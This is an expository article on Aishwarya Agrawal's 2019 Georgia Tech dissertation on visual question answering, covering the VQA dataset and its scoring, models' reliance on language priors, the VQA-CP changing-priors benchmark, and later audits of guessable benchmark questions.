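# Aishwarya Agrawal's PhD thesis "Visual Question Answering and Beyond" (Georgia Tech, 2019)

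## The dissertation, its central question and its awards

*Visual Question Answering and Beyond* is the doctoral dissertation that Aishwarya Agrawal defended at Georgia Tech in August 2019. It concerns visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a natural-language question about a given image. In 2015 Agrawal and her colleagues proposed a free-form, open-ended version of the task and released a large dataset for it. Other groups soon trained models on the dataset, and when Agrawal studied how those models arrived at their answers, she found that many made little use of the image. The rest of the dissertation covers ways to expose this problem and models that rely more on the image.

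### The task

Agrawal's abstract for the university's defense notice, *PhD Dissertation Defense by Aishwarya Agrawal* (2019), includes two sample questions with answers: "What kind of store is this?" ("bakery") and "Is it safe to cross the street?" ("yes"). To name the store, a machine might recognize loaves on a shelf or read a sign. The street question is harder because the machine must find the traffic and the signal, neither of which the question mentions, and then judge the danger.

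The answer to the yes-or-no question is also easier to guess. A person or a machine that says "yes" without seeing the image will be right a good part of the time, but nobody could answer "bakery" with much confidence from the question alone.

Agrawal expected the task to help visually impaired people understand their surroundings and help analysts examine large quantities of surveillance footage. Her abstract also lists interactive teaching for children, personal assistants, and more accessible pictures on social media. A model that guesses from the wording of a question, without using the image, can harm visually impaired users. For example, a blind pedestrian who asks whether it is safe to cross cannot check the answer against the scene.

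In 2015 researchers mostly evaluated vision models by image classification. They fixed a list of categories, such as dogs and cats, trained a model on labeled examples of each, and counted how often it put a new picture into the right one. In an interview with Ella Scallan (2026), *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning*, Agrawal recalled that her group was unhappy with this because a model can learn only the categories its developers specify. A blind user would not limit a conversation to a few categories. Free-form questions let the person asking decide what matters in the picture, and they can be about objects, colors, numbers, places or risks in the same photograph. Agrawal compared asking such questions to testing a child's understanding of a subject.

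### The dissertation and its parts

Agrawal defended the dissertation on 20 August 2019 in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing. Her advisor, Dhruv Batra, chaired the committee. The list of thesis prizes from Sigma Xi (2020), a research honor society, also names only Batra as her advisor. According to *Aishwarya Agrawal*, a profile by Mila, the Montreal research institute where she now works, she worked with both Batra and Devi Parikh. Parikh served on the committee with James Hays of Georgia Tech, C. Lawrence Zitnick of Facebook AI Research and Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind.

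In the abstract, Agrawal says she studies how to create a large dataset for open-ended VQA and score the answers, how to characterize the behavior of VQA models, and how to build models that are "less driven by language biases in training data" and more visually grounded. A visually grounded model bases its answers on the relevant content of the image. To address this last problem, she proposes a new evaluation protocol, model architecture and objective function. The protocol, VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors"), changes the common answers between training and test. The architecture is GVQA, the Grounded VQA model. The objective, adversarial regularization, trains a VQA model against an adversary that receives no image input.

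Her account to Scallan seven years later follows the same order and adds a motive for the middle part. After the dataset was released, many groups built models on it, and the models performed similarly on average. Agrawal was curious about where each model failed and what it was good at, which the averages didn't show, so she wrote a paper with methods for finding out. The remaining work addresses a weakness that she singles out as prevalent at the time, which was that models "wouldn't pay attention to the content of the image" and based their predictions on biases in the dataset's language.

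### The argument

The central question in all of this work is what a good VQA score measures. Agrawal's abstract lists her contributions but leaves the reasoning that connects them mostly implicit, so the following outline reconstructs it from the abstract, her 2018 and 2019 talks, and her 2026 interview.

1. Answering a question about an image should require looking at the image.
2. Models scored well on the VQA dataset while often ignoring the image, because they had learned which answers usually go with which wordings.
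3. A test set with the same common answers as the training set rewards this guessing, and so cannot reveal it.
4. A test set with different common answers can reveal it, because the guesses then go wrong.
5. Designers can push a model towards the image through its architecture and through the objective that they train it on.

A language prior is a regularity that lets a model guess the answer from the question's wording. A hypothetical example shows why the choice of test set matters. In the training set, "yes" is the right answer to 80 of every 100 questions that begin "Is it safe". A question-only model, which never receives the image, can learn to always answer "yes". A second model uses the image and is correct 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. On a test set with the same proportions as the training set, both models score 80%, and adding more test data of the same kind won't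 separate them. If the test set's proportions are reversed, so that "yes" is right only 20 times in 100, the question-only model falls to 20% and the second model stays at 80%.

If a model's score collapses when the common answers change, the model was relying on the old ones. A score that holds up shows only that the model does not depend on those particular regularities. The model may still be using some other shortcut rather than looking at the right part of the picture.

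The premise that answering should require looking is also open to doubt. Regularities in language often reflect regularities in the world, and people use them too. Someone who sees a banana in a black-and-white photograph will say that it is yellow, and will usually be right. A system that threw away all such knowledge would be a poor assistant. Agrawal's wording allows for this, since she aims for models that are *less* driven by biases in the training data. She objects to models relying on a prior when the picture contradicts it.

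In the 2026 interview, Agrawal said performance on the VQA dataset had improved by about 25% over ten years, which she called "very concrete evidence" of progress. She thinks models have now mastered basic perception. Her dissertation still gives reason to ask how much of any such improvement came from better use of the image.

### What "beyond" refers to

Before defending her dissertation, Agrawal gave a series of talks under its title, and the work she presented as "beyond" VQA changed over the series. At Boston University on 31 October 2018, her talk *Visual Question Answering and Beyond* (Agrawal, 2018) ended with very recent work on agents that generate programs for scenes when given an instruction. She gave the same talk, with the same ending, at Stanford eight days later (Agrawal, 2018). This work came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where she had been a research intern. The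 agent receives a description in words and has to write a program, here a set of drawing instructions, that produces a matching scene. Many different scenes can match one description, so Agrawal wanted the programs to be diverse as well as correct. In a sense the task reverses VQA, because the agent responds to words with a picture.

In her talk of the same title at New York University on 1 April 2019, Agrawal (2019) ended instead with agents that act, and the abstract for her defense ends the same way. In the abstract, she writes that most of her past work went towards agents that can "see" and "talk", whereas many practical applications need agents that can also act. Her example, given under future directions, is a machine that moves around a house and carries out commands in ordinary language. The abstract doesn't mention program generation, so the DeepMind work is probably not a main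 part of the dissertation. "Beyond" seems to refer to future work discussed at the end, and the results themselves concern VQA.

She kept this outlook. In 2026 she told Scallan that she was interested in using the knowledge inside large language and vision-language models to teach robots low-level control. She noted that a language model can already list the steps for making an omelette, but the hard part for a robot is breaking the egg, which requires knowing how to hold it and with how much force. She hopes that models trained on internet data contain some of that knowledge, but concedes that they have not yet proved useful for low-level control.

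### Her share and the joint work

The dataset was a team effort, and at least one other dissertation also reports it. Agrawal, Jiasen Lu and Stanislaw Antol were equal first authors of the journal version of the dataset paper, and all three were at Virginia Tech when they did the work. Their co-authors were Batra and Parikh, then also at Virginia Tech, Margaret Mitchell of Microsoft Research, and Zitnick. Batra, Parikh and Zitnick, three of the five members of Agrawal's committee, had therefore helped create the benchmark whose scores she was questioning. They were well placed to judge the details, but much of the criticism in the dissertation came from inside the project.

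Lu also went on to earn a doctorate at Georgia Tech. In the abstract of *Visually grounded language understanding and generation* (2020), Lu writes "we collected" about the dataset and "I propose" about a co-attention mechanism, a model component that reasons jointly about the image and the question. Lu also wanted answers to be based more firmly on the image, but approached the problem mainly by designing models, and extended it to image captions and dialogue about pictures. The study of what VQA scores conceal is much more distinctive of Agrawal's thesis.

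Agrawal's choice of pronouns is similar. Speaking to Scallan, she used "we" for the task and the dataset. She said that she wrote the paper on model behavior, in which "we" proposed the methods, and that "I" proposed the later architectures, objectives and evaluation protocols. In the 2018 talks, however, she called these later proposals "our works". The dissertation includes joint work, but Agrawal was a main contributor to the analysis of biased models, which occupied her for most of her doctorate.

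### Recognition

The dissertation itself received three awards. The most widely known is the Doctoral Dissertation Award, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives jointly with ACM SIGAI, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery. For 2019, AAAI lists Jiajun Wu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the winner, for *Learning to See the Physical World*, with honorable mentions for Agrawal and for Li Dong of the University of Edinburgh. ACM SIGAI (2021) calls the honorable mentions runners-up.

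The other two awards came from within Georgia Tech. In 2020, the university's chapter of Sigma Xi gave Agrawal one of its ten Best Ph.D. Thesis awards, each with a plaque, a certificate and $1,000. The winners came from across the sciences and engineering, and two of them, Agrawal and Caitlyn Seim, were from the School of Interactive Computing. Georgia Tech's report on the pair, *Two IC Grads Earn Sigma Xi Best Ph.D. Thesis Awards* (2020), quotes Agrawal's hope for virtual assistants that "can see and talk" and that help visually impaired users. She also received the College of Computing Dissertation Award, which Mila dates to 2020.

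Her fellowships are separate from the dissertation's awards because sponsors chose her for them as a student, before she had finished the dissertation. She held an NVIDIA Graduate Fellowship for 2018–2019. She also won fellowships from Google and Facebook in 2019 but declined both because she was about to graduate.

The 2025 Mark Everingham Prize, sometimes listed beside the thesis awards, went to "The VQA Series of Challenges", annual competitions in which research groups compared their models on the VQA dataset. The pattern analysis and machine intelligence (PAMI) technical committee of the engineering society IEEE gives the prize for selfless contributions of significant benefit to other computer vision researchers. The record of winners in the committee's *For Contributions to the Computer Vision Community* includes the citation "For stimulating a new strand of vision and language research."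 Agrawal led the organization of the first challenge in 2016 and co-organized the next three, according to the speaker's biography for her later Oxford talk, *Visual Question Answering*.

The committee named Agrawal, Yash Goyal, Ayush Shrivastava, Batra, Parikh and collaborators as recipients. The VQA project thanks 31 further contributors on its website, including Lu, Antol, Mitchell and Zitnick, the original dataset paper's other authors. The prize went to a team for running a shared benchmark over many years, though Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal awarded Everingham Prize 2025* (2025) presents it chiefly as an honor for the institute's own professor.

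## The VQA dataset, its accuracy score and how models earned it

### Collecting the questions and answers

VQA v1, the first version of the dataset, contains questions about 204,721 photographs and 50,000 abstract scenes built from clip art (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015, *VQA*). The photographs come from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. The clip art was for researchers who wanted to work on reasoning without having to recognize objects in real photographs.

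Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, wrote three questions per picture. In pilot studies, the team asked them for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and the robot version produced the most interesting and diverse questions. The final instructions described a robot that already recognized objects, scenes, facial expressions and colors, and told workers to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any person could easily answer while looking at the picture. The designers knew from the start that guessing was a risk, since the instructions also asked for questions that a person could not answer without the image and warned against generic questions that would suit many other scenes.

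Ten other workers then answered each question with a brief phrase. For the photographs, 89.32% of the answers are a single word, and the answer to about 38% of the questions is "yes" or "no".

### The accuracy formula

An answer counts as fully correct if at least three annotators gave it:

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1)

To calculate the final accuracy, Agrawal and colleagues score a model's answer against each possible set of nine of the ten human answers, then average the ten results. This treats models and people alike, because a person's answer can be compared with only nine others.

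| Matching answers out of ten | Scores over the ten sets of nine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one set gives 0, nine give 1/3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | two sets give 1/3, eight give 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | three sets give 2/3, seven give 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | all ten sets give 1 | 1 |

The formula can give full marks to conflicting answers. If six annotators say "yes" and four say "no", both answers score 1. But an answer gets credit only if its wording matches an annotator's exactly, after the scoring program strips out capitals, punctuation and articles and turns number words into digits. "Joyful" scores 0 if every annotator wrote "happy", and if ten annotators phrase their answers in ten different ways, no answer can score above 0.3. The team rejected softer measures based on word similarity because these often group words that should be kept separate, such as "left" and "right".

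### Scores with and without the image

To test whether answering the questions required the image, the team compared people and models that had it with people and models that did not. The scores below are percentages for the photographs. People's scores and models' scores come from different portions of the test data.

| Who answered | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always says "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
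| People without the image | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| Best model, without its image half | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Best model | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People with the image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

Seeing the picture more than doubled people's scores but raised the best model's score by only about seven points. Half of this model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of neural network for sequences, which processes the question word by word and turns it into a list of numbers. The other half turns the picture into a second list, using a network trained to classify images. The model multiplies the two lists number by number, then picks one of the 1,000 most frequent answers. It therefore chooses from a fixed list, although Agrawal's group had objected to the fixed categories of image classification.

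The question-only model also beat people who couldn't see the image, by almost ten points. It had learned from hundreds of thousands of questions with their answers. "Yes" makes up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions, and "2" makes up 26.04% of the numerical answers. The people had no such statistics. The team also wanted to use their answers as convincing wrong options in a multiple-choice version of the task, so it told them that they could not answer correctly and asked for a "plausible" answer, which is not necessarily the most common one. On yes/no questions, they did worse than a program that always answers "yes". Their 40.81% therefore underestimates how well people could guess if they tried.

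The image helped most with questions that can be answered from the general look of a scene. In a simpler version of the model, which represents a question by the words it contains, adding the image raised accuracy on "What sport" questions from 37.96% to 81.12%. It made almost no difference on "Is there" questions (86.50% without the image and 86.37% with it), and it lowered accuracy on "How many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%. Counting requires finding each object, which is hard to do from a single summary of the whole picture.

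Agrawal and colleagues also estimated that their best model performed as well as a child aged 4.74. They asked workers how old a person would have to be to answer each question, which gave an average of 8.98 years, and then weighted these ages by the model's accuracy. The result is close to 8.98 multiplied by the model's overall accuracy, so it adds little to the accuracy score. The same calculation would give the question-only model an age of about four and a half.

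### The 2016 study of model behavior

By 2016 most models scored between 60% and 70%, and only five points separated the top nine entries in that year's VQA Challenge. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, looked for differences that these averages hid. They tested three models on the validation set:

- CNN+LSTM, the best model from the dataset paper, which scored 54.13%.
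- An attention model by Lu and colleagues, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of the picture and of the question. It scored 57.02%.
- MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling), the winner of the 2016 challenge, which also uses attention and has a richer way of combining image and question features. It scored 60.36%.

They first tested whether the models failed on unfamiliar cases. For each test question and its image, they found the most similar training examples in the model's internal representation and calculated the average distance to them. Accuracy tended to fall as distance grew for CNN+LSTM (a correlation of −0.41) and the attention model (−0.42). For MCB, the correlation was −0.14, which was not significant. These figures probably overstate the relationship, because the researchers chose the number of neighbors that gave the strongest correlation for each model. The distances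 also come from three different internal representations, so the correlations are only loosely comparable between models.

The link was stronger for unfamiliar answers. When the correct answer differed from the answers to the nearest training examples, all three models tended to fail, with correlations of −0.62, −0.62 and −0.47. For example, CNN+LSTM's training data included questions about the color of traffic cones, but the cones in the nearest examples were orange. The model failed on a picture of green cones, although both "green" and "cone" had appeared in training. The paper concludes that the models lacked compositionality, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts.

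To find out how much of each question the models used, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh fed the questions in a few words at a time. After half the question, CNN+LSTM gave its final answer 40% of the time, the attention model 49% and MCB 45%. At that point, the models reached 68%, 74% and 67% of their accuracy with the full question. Given "How many different directions are the benches facing?", CNN+LSTM answered "2" after the words "How many" and never changed its answer. The listed correct answer was "3", but "2" still scored 90%, which means that three of the ten annotators had given it. Reaching an answer early isn't always a fault, since the first words of an English question often contain most of what matters, as when "What type of surface" is enough to make "grass" a reasonable guess.

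The last test measured how often a model gave the same answer to a question when the image changed. It used the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 different images in the validation set. CNN+LSTM gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions. The attention model did so on 42% and MCB on 40%, which suggests that attention made the models somewhat more responsive to the image.

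The threshold of one half is a weak test for yes/no questions, because a model that answers only "yes" or "no" has to repeat one of them for at least half the images, even if it examines every picture carefully. Repeating an answer can also be correct. Workers wrote their questions while looking at the picture, so they tended to ask "What covers the ground?" when the ground was covered with snow. On questions where the models gave one answer for just over half the images, their accuracy was 56%, 60% and 73%, in each case above their overall average, so models could score well on this dataset by repeating answers.

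The paper calls the models "myopic", "stubborn" and prone to "jump to conclusions", but stresses that these words are only labels for communicating the results and don't imply that the models are human-like. It also concedes that the behavior is in some sense "correct". Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the answers in the data, so a model that has learned the data's statistics is doing what it was trained to do.

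Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical version of this point. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The lowest average loss that a model can reach with the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once both are known. Without the image, the lowest possible loss is H(A | Q). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

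I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose that the image always settles a yes/no question. If "yes" is correct half the time, ignoring the image adds 1 bit per question to a model's loss. The added loss falls to 0.72 bits if "yes" is correct 80% of the time, and to 0.29 bits at 95%. It is still above zero, so the best possible model uses the image. The theorem explains why training only weakly favors using the image when answers are predictable.

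### Ten years of higher scores

MCB scored 66.47% on the test set of the 2016 challenge and people scored 83.30%, according to the results table in *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016), which describes a rival entry. By 2021 most researchers were using VQA v2, the successor dataset, which pairs each question with two similar images for which the answers differ. Sheng, Singh and colleagues wrote in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) that scores on VQA v2 were starting to approach human accuracy. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (2021) reported the first model to match it.

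In her interview with Scallan, Agrawal put the improvement over ten years at about 25%, which fits this history. She could have meant 25 percentage points or a quarter of the starting score. Adding 25 points to the 58.16% that the dataset paper's best model scored on the main test set gives about 83%, as does raising MCB's 66.47% by a quarter. Either way, models would now score roughly what people did on VQA v1, although scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

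Matching human accuracy on this measure is less impressive than it sounds, because people lose points whenever they choose different words from the annotators, while a model trained on the dataset learns which words annotators prefer. In 2015, the workers who wrote the dataset's questions tried to stump an imaginary robot. Six years later, Sheng and colleagues had people question a leading VQA model about an image until they found something it got wrong. A wide range of other leading models also did poorly on the resulting questions.

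Some of the remaining errors still reflect priors. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two compact models on 2,000 VQA v2 questions. The larger model was 7.8 points more accurate, but 20.4% of its errors fell under "prior bias", compared with 4.2% of the smaller model's.

The strictness about wording became a bigger problem as models changed. A model trained on VQA v1 or v2 learns to give short answers like the annotators', but newer models often answer without that training and use their own words. In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) collected human judgments on about 22,100 answers from four models. In 16.33% of cases, at least four of five judges called the answer correct while its VQA accuracy was below 0.5. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that the judges rejected, occurred in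 only 1.72%. The researchers sorted 400 wrongly penalized answers by hand and found that the most common reasons were that the question had several good answers (34.25%), that the answer was more or less detailed than the annotators' (27.75%) and that it was a synonym (21%).

Their replacement, LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), gives a language model the question, the annotators' answers and the candidate answer, along with eight worked examples. The language model writes a short justification and then a rating from 1 to 3, which is converted to a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, LAVE's rank correlation with human judgment was 0.69 overall, compared with 0.60 for VQA accuracy. LAVE had no advantage on a model that had been trained on a VQA dataset and gave more wrong answers, partly because the grader was too lenient, for example accepting "sink" as an answer to "What is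 this kind of sink called?"

LAVE corrects for differences in wording but not for guessing. Its grader normally isn't given the image, and a lucky guess gets the same score as an answer based on the image. Exact matching makes newer models look worse than they are, while predictable answers make them look better.

### Removing the image from current benchmarks

Researchers still run the question-only test from 2015, now mostly on vision-language models, which take images and text and usually learn from large amounts of web data. Some of the most striking results come from models trained on a benchmark's own questions. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a study of questions about surgical images, a model scored 79.4 on questions about the surgeon's action with the image and still scored 72.6 without it. When the questions were reworded to contain fewer clues to the answer, it scored 29.7 even with the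 image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists who could see the X-rays by more than 10% on average. The question-only model of 2015 had beaten people who couldn't see the pictures.

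Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks with no such training. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and they often described images they had not been given. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped on most kinds of question. Telling a model that the image is missing may therefore lead researchers to underestimate what it can do without one.

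The 70–80% figure can mislead because it doesn't subtract chance. A model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with the image, and 50% without it by pure guessing, keeps 71% of its accuracy while knowing nothing about the answers. The paper proposes removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, but this has a related problem. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it cut GPT-5.1's score with images from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five options. The model guessed wrong without the image on every question that remains, so it fails whenever it falls back on that guess. *MicroVQA* (2025) adds that a question can be about visual content even if a model can guess its answer.

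Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) show how much chance can matter in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*. They examined MMStar, whose designers had already filtered out questions that language models could answer without the image. On 20.2% of the questions, three models together did no better with the image than without it. The researchers still got 17.0% when they shuffled the no-image results across questions, so chance could account for all but about three points. On more than half of the questions with no gain, all three models were wrong both with and without the image, which may only mean the questions were too hard.

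In a larger audit, *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of luck by averaging eight attempts from each of five models. They removed questions that the models answered correctly without the image more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions, which eliminated 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. After they also removed easy and faulty questions, the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98), even though average scores dropped by 20.3%. In the *Mirage* study, by contrast, filtering changed the order of three closely matched models on two of three benchmarks. Guessable questions seem to distort scores much more than the broad ranking, but they can change the order of models with similar scores.

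A model can guess answers from general knowledge or from quirks of the benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by training a text-only model on most of a benchmark's test questions and scoring it on the rest, rotating until every question has been scored. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2", which was also the most common number answer in VQA v1. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the same training didn't help, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, mostly by relying on what it already knew.

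Some recent benchmarks largely avoid the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) controls the phrasing of its questions, and six open models scored between 5.2% and 8.7% on the basic ones without the image. Even within one study, by Ahmed and colleagues, the image added anywhere from 1.2 to 77.3 points of accuracy across ten domains.

A large drop in accuracy without the image still doesn't establish visual grounding. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. All of them fell to near chance without the image. But when the researchers blacked out only the object, Qwen3-VL-8B still said it was there 94% of the time, compared with 99% for the intact picture. When they replaced the object with something unrelated, the models they tested still said "yes" in 27% to 63%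 of cases. The models needed a picture, but they could often infer the object from its surroundings.

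## Tests that change which answers are common

Researchers can also keep the image and change which answers are usually right between training and testing. VQA v1 does not do this. "Tennis" is the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions in both its training and validation sets, and 32.49% of the question-answer pairs in the validation set also occur in training. A program that ignores the image and always gives the most common training answer for a question's type, meaning its first few words, scores 35.13%. A model can therefore answer "tennis" correctly without recognizing the racket.

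### Balanced pairs and withheld combinations

In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the priors by balancing the data. They built VQA v2 by collecting, for each question in VQA v1, a second, similar image with a different answer. A question about the color of a white plate, for example, might be paired with a second photograph showing a blue plate. A question-only model has to give the same answer for both images, so if the annotators agree on the answer for each image, the model can be right about only one.

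Balancing lowered the question-only model's score from 48.23% to 43.01%. Most of the effect was on yes/no questions, where the score fell from 79.05% to 67.95%. That is still well above half, so either the pairing was incomplete or annotators often disagreed. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) points out that VQA v2 also has similar answers in training and test, so a model can still use whatever priors remain.

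In *C-VQA* (2017), Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues instead withheld some combinations of question and answer from training. They reduced each question to its main concepts, so that "What color are the cones?" and "What is the color of the cones?" both became "what, color, cone". They then grouped questions with the same concepts and answer, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A model might train on orange cones and green plates, then be tested on green cones.

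Of the individual concepts in the test set, 98.8% also occur in training, weighted by how often they appear in the test set. The same photograph can appear in both the training and test sets with different questions, which might have made the test easier. To check, the team split VQA v1 at random into sets that shared images, and accuracy rose by only about 1%.

### How VQA-CP changes the priors

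*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* introduced VQA-CP, which uses much broader groups. All "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" move together, whatever the object is. The procedure has four steps:

1. Merge the training and validation questions of VQA v1 or v2, and group them by question type and correct answer.
2. Take the next group and put it in the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
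3. List the words in the test groups' question types and answers that the training set still lacks. Add to the training set whichever unassigned group covers the most of them.
4. Repeat until the test set holds about a third of the data, then put all the remaining groups in the training set.

Here is a hypothetical dataset of 900 questions:

| Question type | Answer | Questions | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
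| What color is the | black | 300 | Test |
| What color are the | black | 100 | Training |
| What color is the | white | 300 | Training |
| What color is the | red | 200 | Training |

The first group goes to the test set, so the words "what", "color", "is", "the" and "black" now need to appear in training. Each of the other three groups covers four of the five. Suppose the procedure breaks the tie by choosing the second group, which goes to training. The test set already has a third of the questions, so the last two groups also go to training, and they supply the missing "is".

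A model that always answers "white" to "What color is the" questions would be right on 300 of the 500 in training and on none in the test. But a model that learned to recognize black from the "What color are the" questions could answer those test questions.

In VQA-CP v1, "white" and "red" are common training answers to "What color" questions, but "black" is the most common answer in the test set. The training set contains 98.04% of the words in the test questions, excluding function words such as "is" and "the", and its 1,000 most common answers cover 95.07% of the test answers. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore can't explain a large fall in accuracy.

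### Results on the new splits

The table shows overall accuracy in percent. The researchers trained each model separately for each dataset. The two papers report slightly different VQA v1 scores for CNN+LSTM, and the table uses the score from the VQA-CP paper.

| Model | VQA v1 | C-VQA | VQA-CP v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer per question type | 35.13 | – | 8.39 |
| Question-only model | 48.23 | – | 20.16 |
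| CNN+LSTM | 54.40 | 46.69 | 23.51 |
| Neural module networks | 54.83 | 49.05 | 29.64 |
| Stacked Attention Network (SAN) | 55.86 | 45.25 | 26.88 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 54.15 | 34.39 |

Every model lost accuracy on C-VQA and far more on VQA-CP v1. The first program should score zero on VQA-CP, since no question type has the same answers in training and test. It scores above zero because annotators sometimes disagree, and a minority answer earns partial credit.

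Models also lost accuracy on VQA-CP v2, even though it re-divides a balanced dataset, VQA v2. MCB fell from 59.71% on VQA v2 to 36.33% on VQA-CP v2, and the question-only model fell from 43.01% to 15.95%.

Neural module networks overtook SAN on both new splits. A neural module network parses the question and assembles a network from small parts with separate jobs, such as finding a dog or counting the dogs. This should help with new combinations, because the part that finds cones can work with any color. The model also encodes the whole question with an LSTM, which helps with grammar, such as choosing between "kite" and "kites", but also learns priors. Agrawal and her co-authors suspect the LSTM is why the model still lost accuracy, although the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

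The C-VQA and VQA-CP papers, which share the same four authors, disagree about how much C-VQA's answers change between training and test. The C-VQA paper calls the answers for a given question type "significantly different" and gives the example of "What sport" questions, whose most frequent answer changes from "tennis" to "skiing". The VQA-CP paper says that C-VQA's answers do not change much.

C-VQA probably shifts the priors for some question types and leaves others almost intact. SAN's accuracy on yes/no questions was 78.54% on VQA v1, 66.96% on C-VQA and only 35.34% on VQA-CP v1. C-VQA puts "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?" in separate groups, so the overall mix of "yes" and "no" answers to "Is there a" questions can stay similar across the training and test sets. "What sport is this?" contains so few concepts that all its "tennis" answers fall in one set or the other. The lower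 scores on C-VQA therefore reflect difficulty with both new combinations and changed priors, and are not a clean measure of compositionality.

### Whether a lower score means that a model ignored the image

A model can use the image properly and still lose accuracy when the priors change. With Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer, Bayes' rule gives:

P(A | Q, V) ∝ P(V | A, Q) × P(A | Q)

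The last factor is the prior. Suppose a dim photograph of a plate is three times as likely if the plate is black as if it is white, but white plates were four times as common in training. "White" is then the better answer, with odds of 4 to 3. If black plates are four times as common in the test set, the odds become 12 to 1 in favor of black, so a model that still uses the training odds will usually be wrong about such photographs.

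Agrawal and her co-authors accept that priors can be useful. In the VQA-CP paper, they suggest that future models could use knowledge such as the usual color of the sky when they have low confidence about what the picture shows.

On yes/no questions in VQA-CP v1, SAN scored 35.34% and the question-only model scored 35.72%. Random guessing would score about 50%. To do much worse, a model has to keep giving the answers that were common in training. For "Is there a" questions, the usual answer was "no" in training and "yes" in the test set, and accuracy fell by about 70% for all the models.

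MCB did much better on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers. It scored 39.90%, while the question-only model scored 8.34%. Its lead on these questions was larger than on VQA v1 (about 32 points instead of 23). MCB clearly used the image for many of them, although its overall score fell by more than 26 points.

### How models can exploit the reversed answers

VQA-CP is also open to a different kind of guessing. Answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, so someone who knows this can score well by avoiding the usual answer. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, built deliberately useless programs to measure how well this strategy could score.

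One program ignored the image and answered at random, weighting each answer by the reciprocal of its count in the training data for that question type. If "no" is right 80% of the time in training, the program answers "yes" 80% of the time. On a test set with exactly reversed proportions, it would be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). On VQA-CP v2, it scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, while the best published methods in the comparison scored 72.78% and 31.12%. It scored only 0.02% on all other questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work.

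Another experiment always replaced an ordinary attention model's top answer with its second choice. This raised yes/no accuracy from 42.98% to 82.44%. On 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where the usual answers still applied, the same change lowered yes/no accuracy from 79.45% to 44.12%.

Researchers could exploit the reversal without meaning to. VQA-CP has no separate validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that most groups used the test set to choose their models' settings and decide when to stop training. These choices favored models that happened to avoid the answers that were common in training.

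Researchers usually checked a method for side effects by retraining the model on VQA v2 and seeing whether it still did well, but this could hide a loss of accuracy. Teney and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for giving the correct answer to a question paired with a random image. With a heavy penalty, it scored 55.37% on the VQA-CP test, above every published method they listed, but its accuracy on held-out training questions fell by 10.5 points, from 64.73% to 54.24%. When they retrained the model on VQA v2, where answers are more evenly distributed, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points.

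They still considered VQA-CP useful. They recommended testing the same trained model on held-out questions where answers are as common as they were in training, and focusing on questions whose answers are not numbers or yes/no. They also wanted future benchmarks to include several kinds and degrees of change, since a method that works for one reversal may fail on another.

The critique weakens later rankings much more than it does the original finding. SAN, MCB and neural module networks predate VQA-CP, so their designers could not have designed them around the reversal. Tuning these models on the test set would probably have raised their scores, so the collapse in their yes/no accuracy is still good evidence that they relied on the old answers. A high score from a method designed for VQA-CP is weaker evidence of visual grounding.

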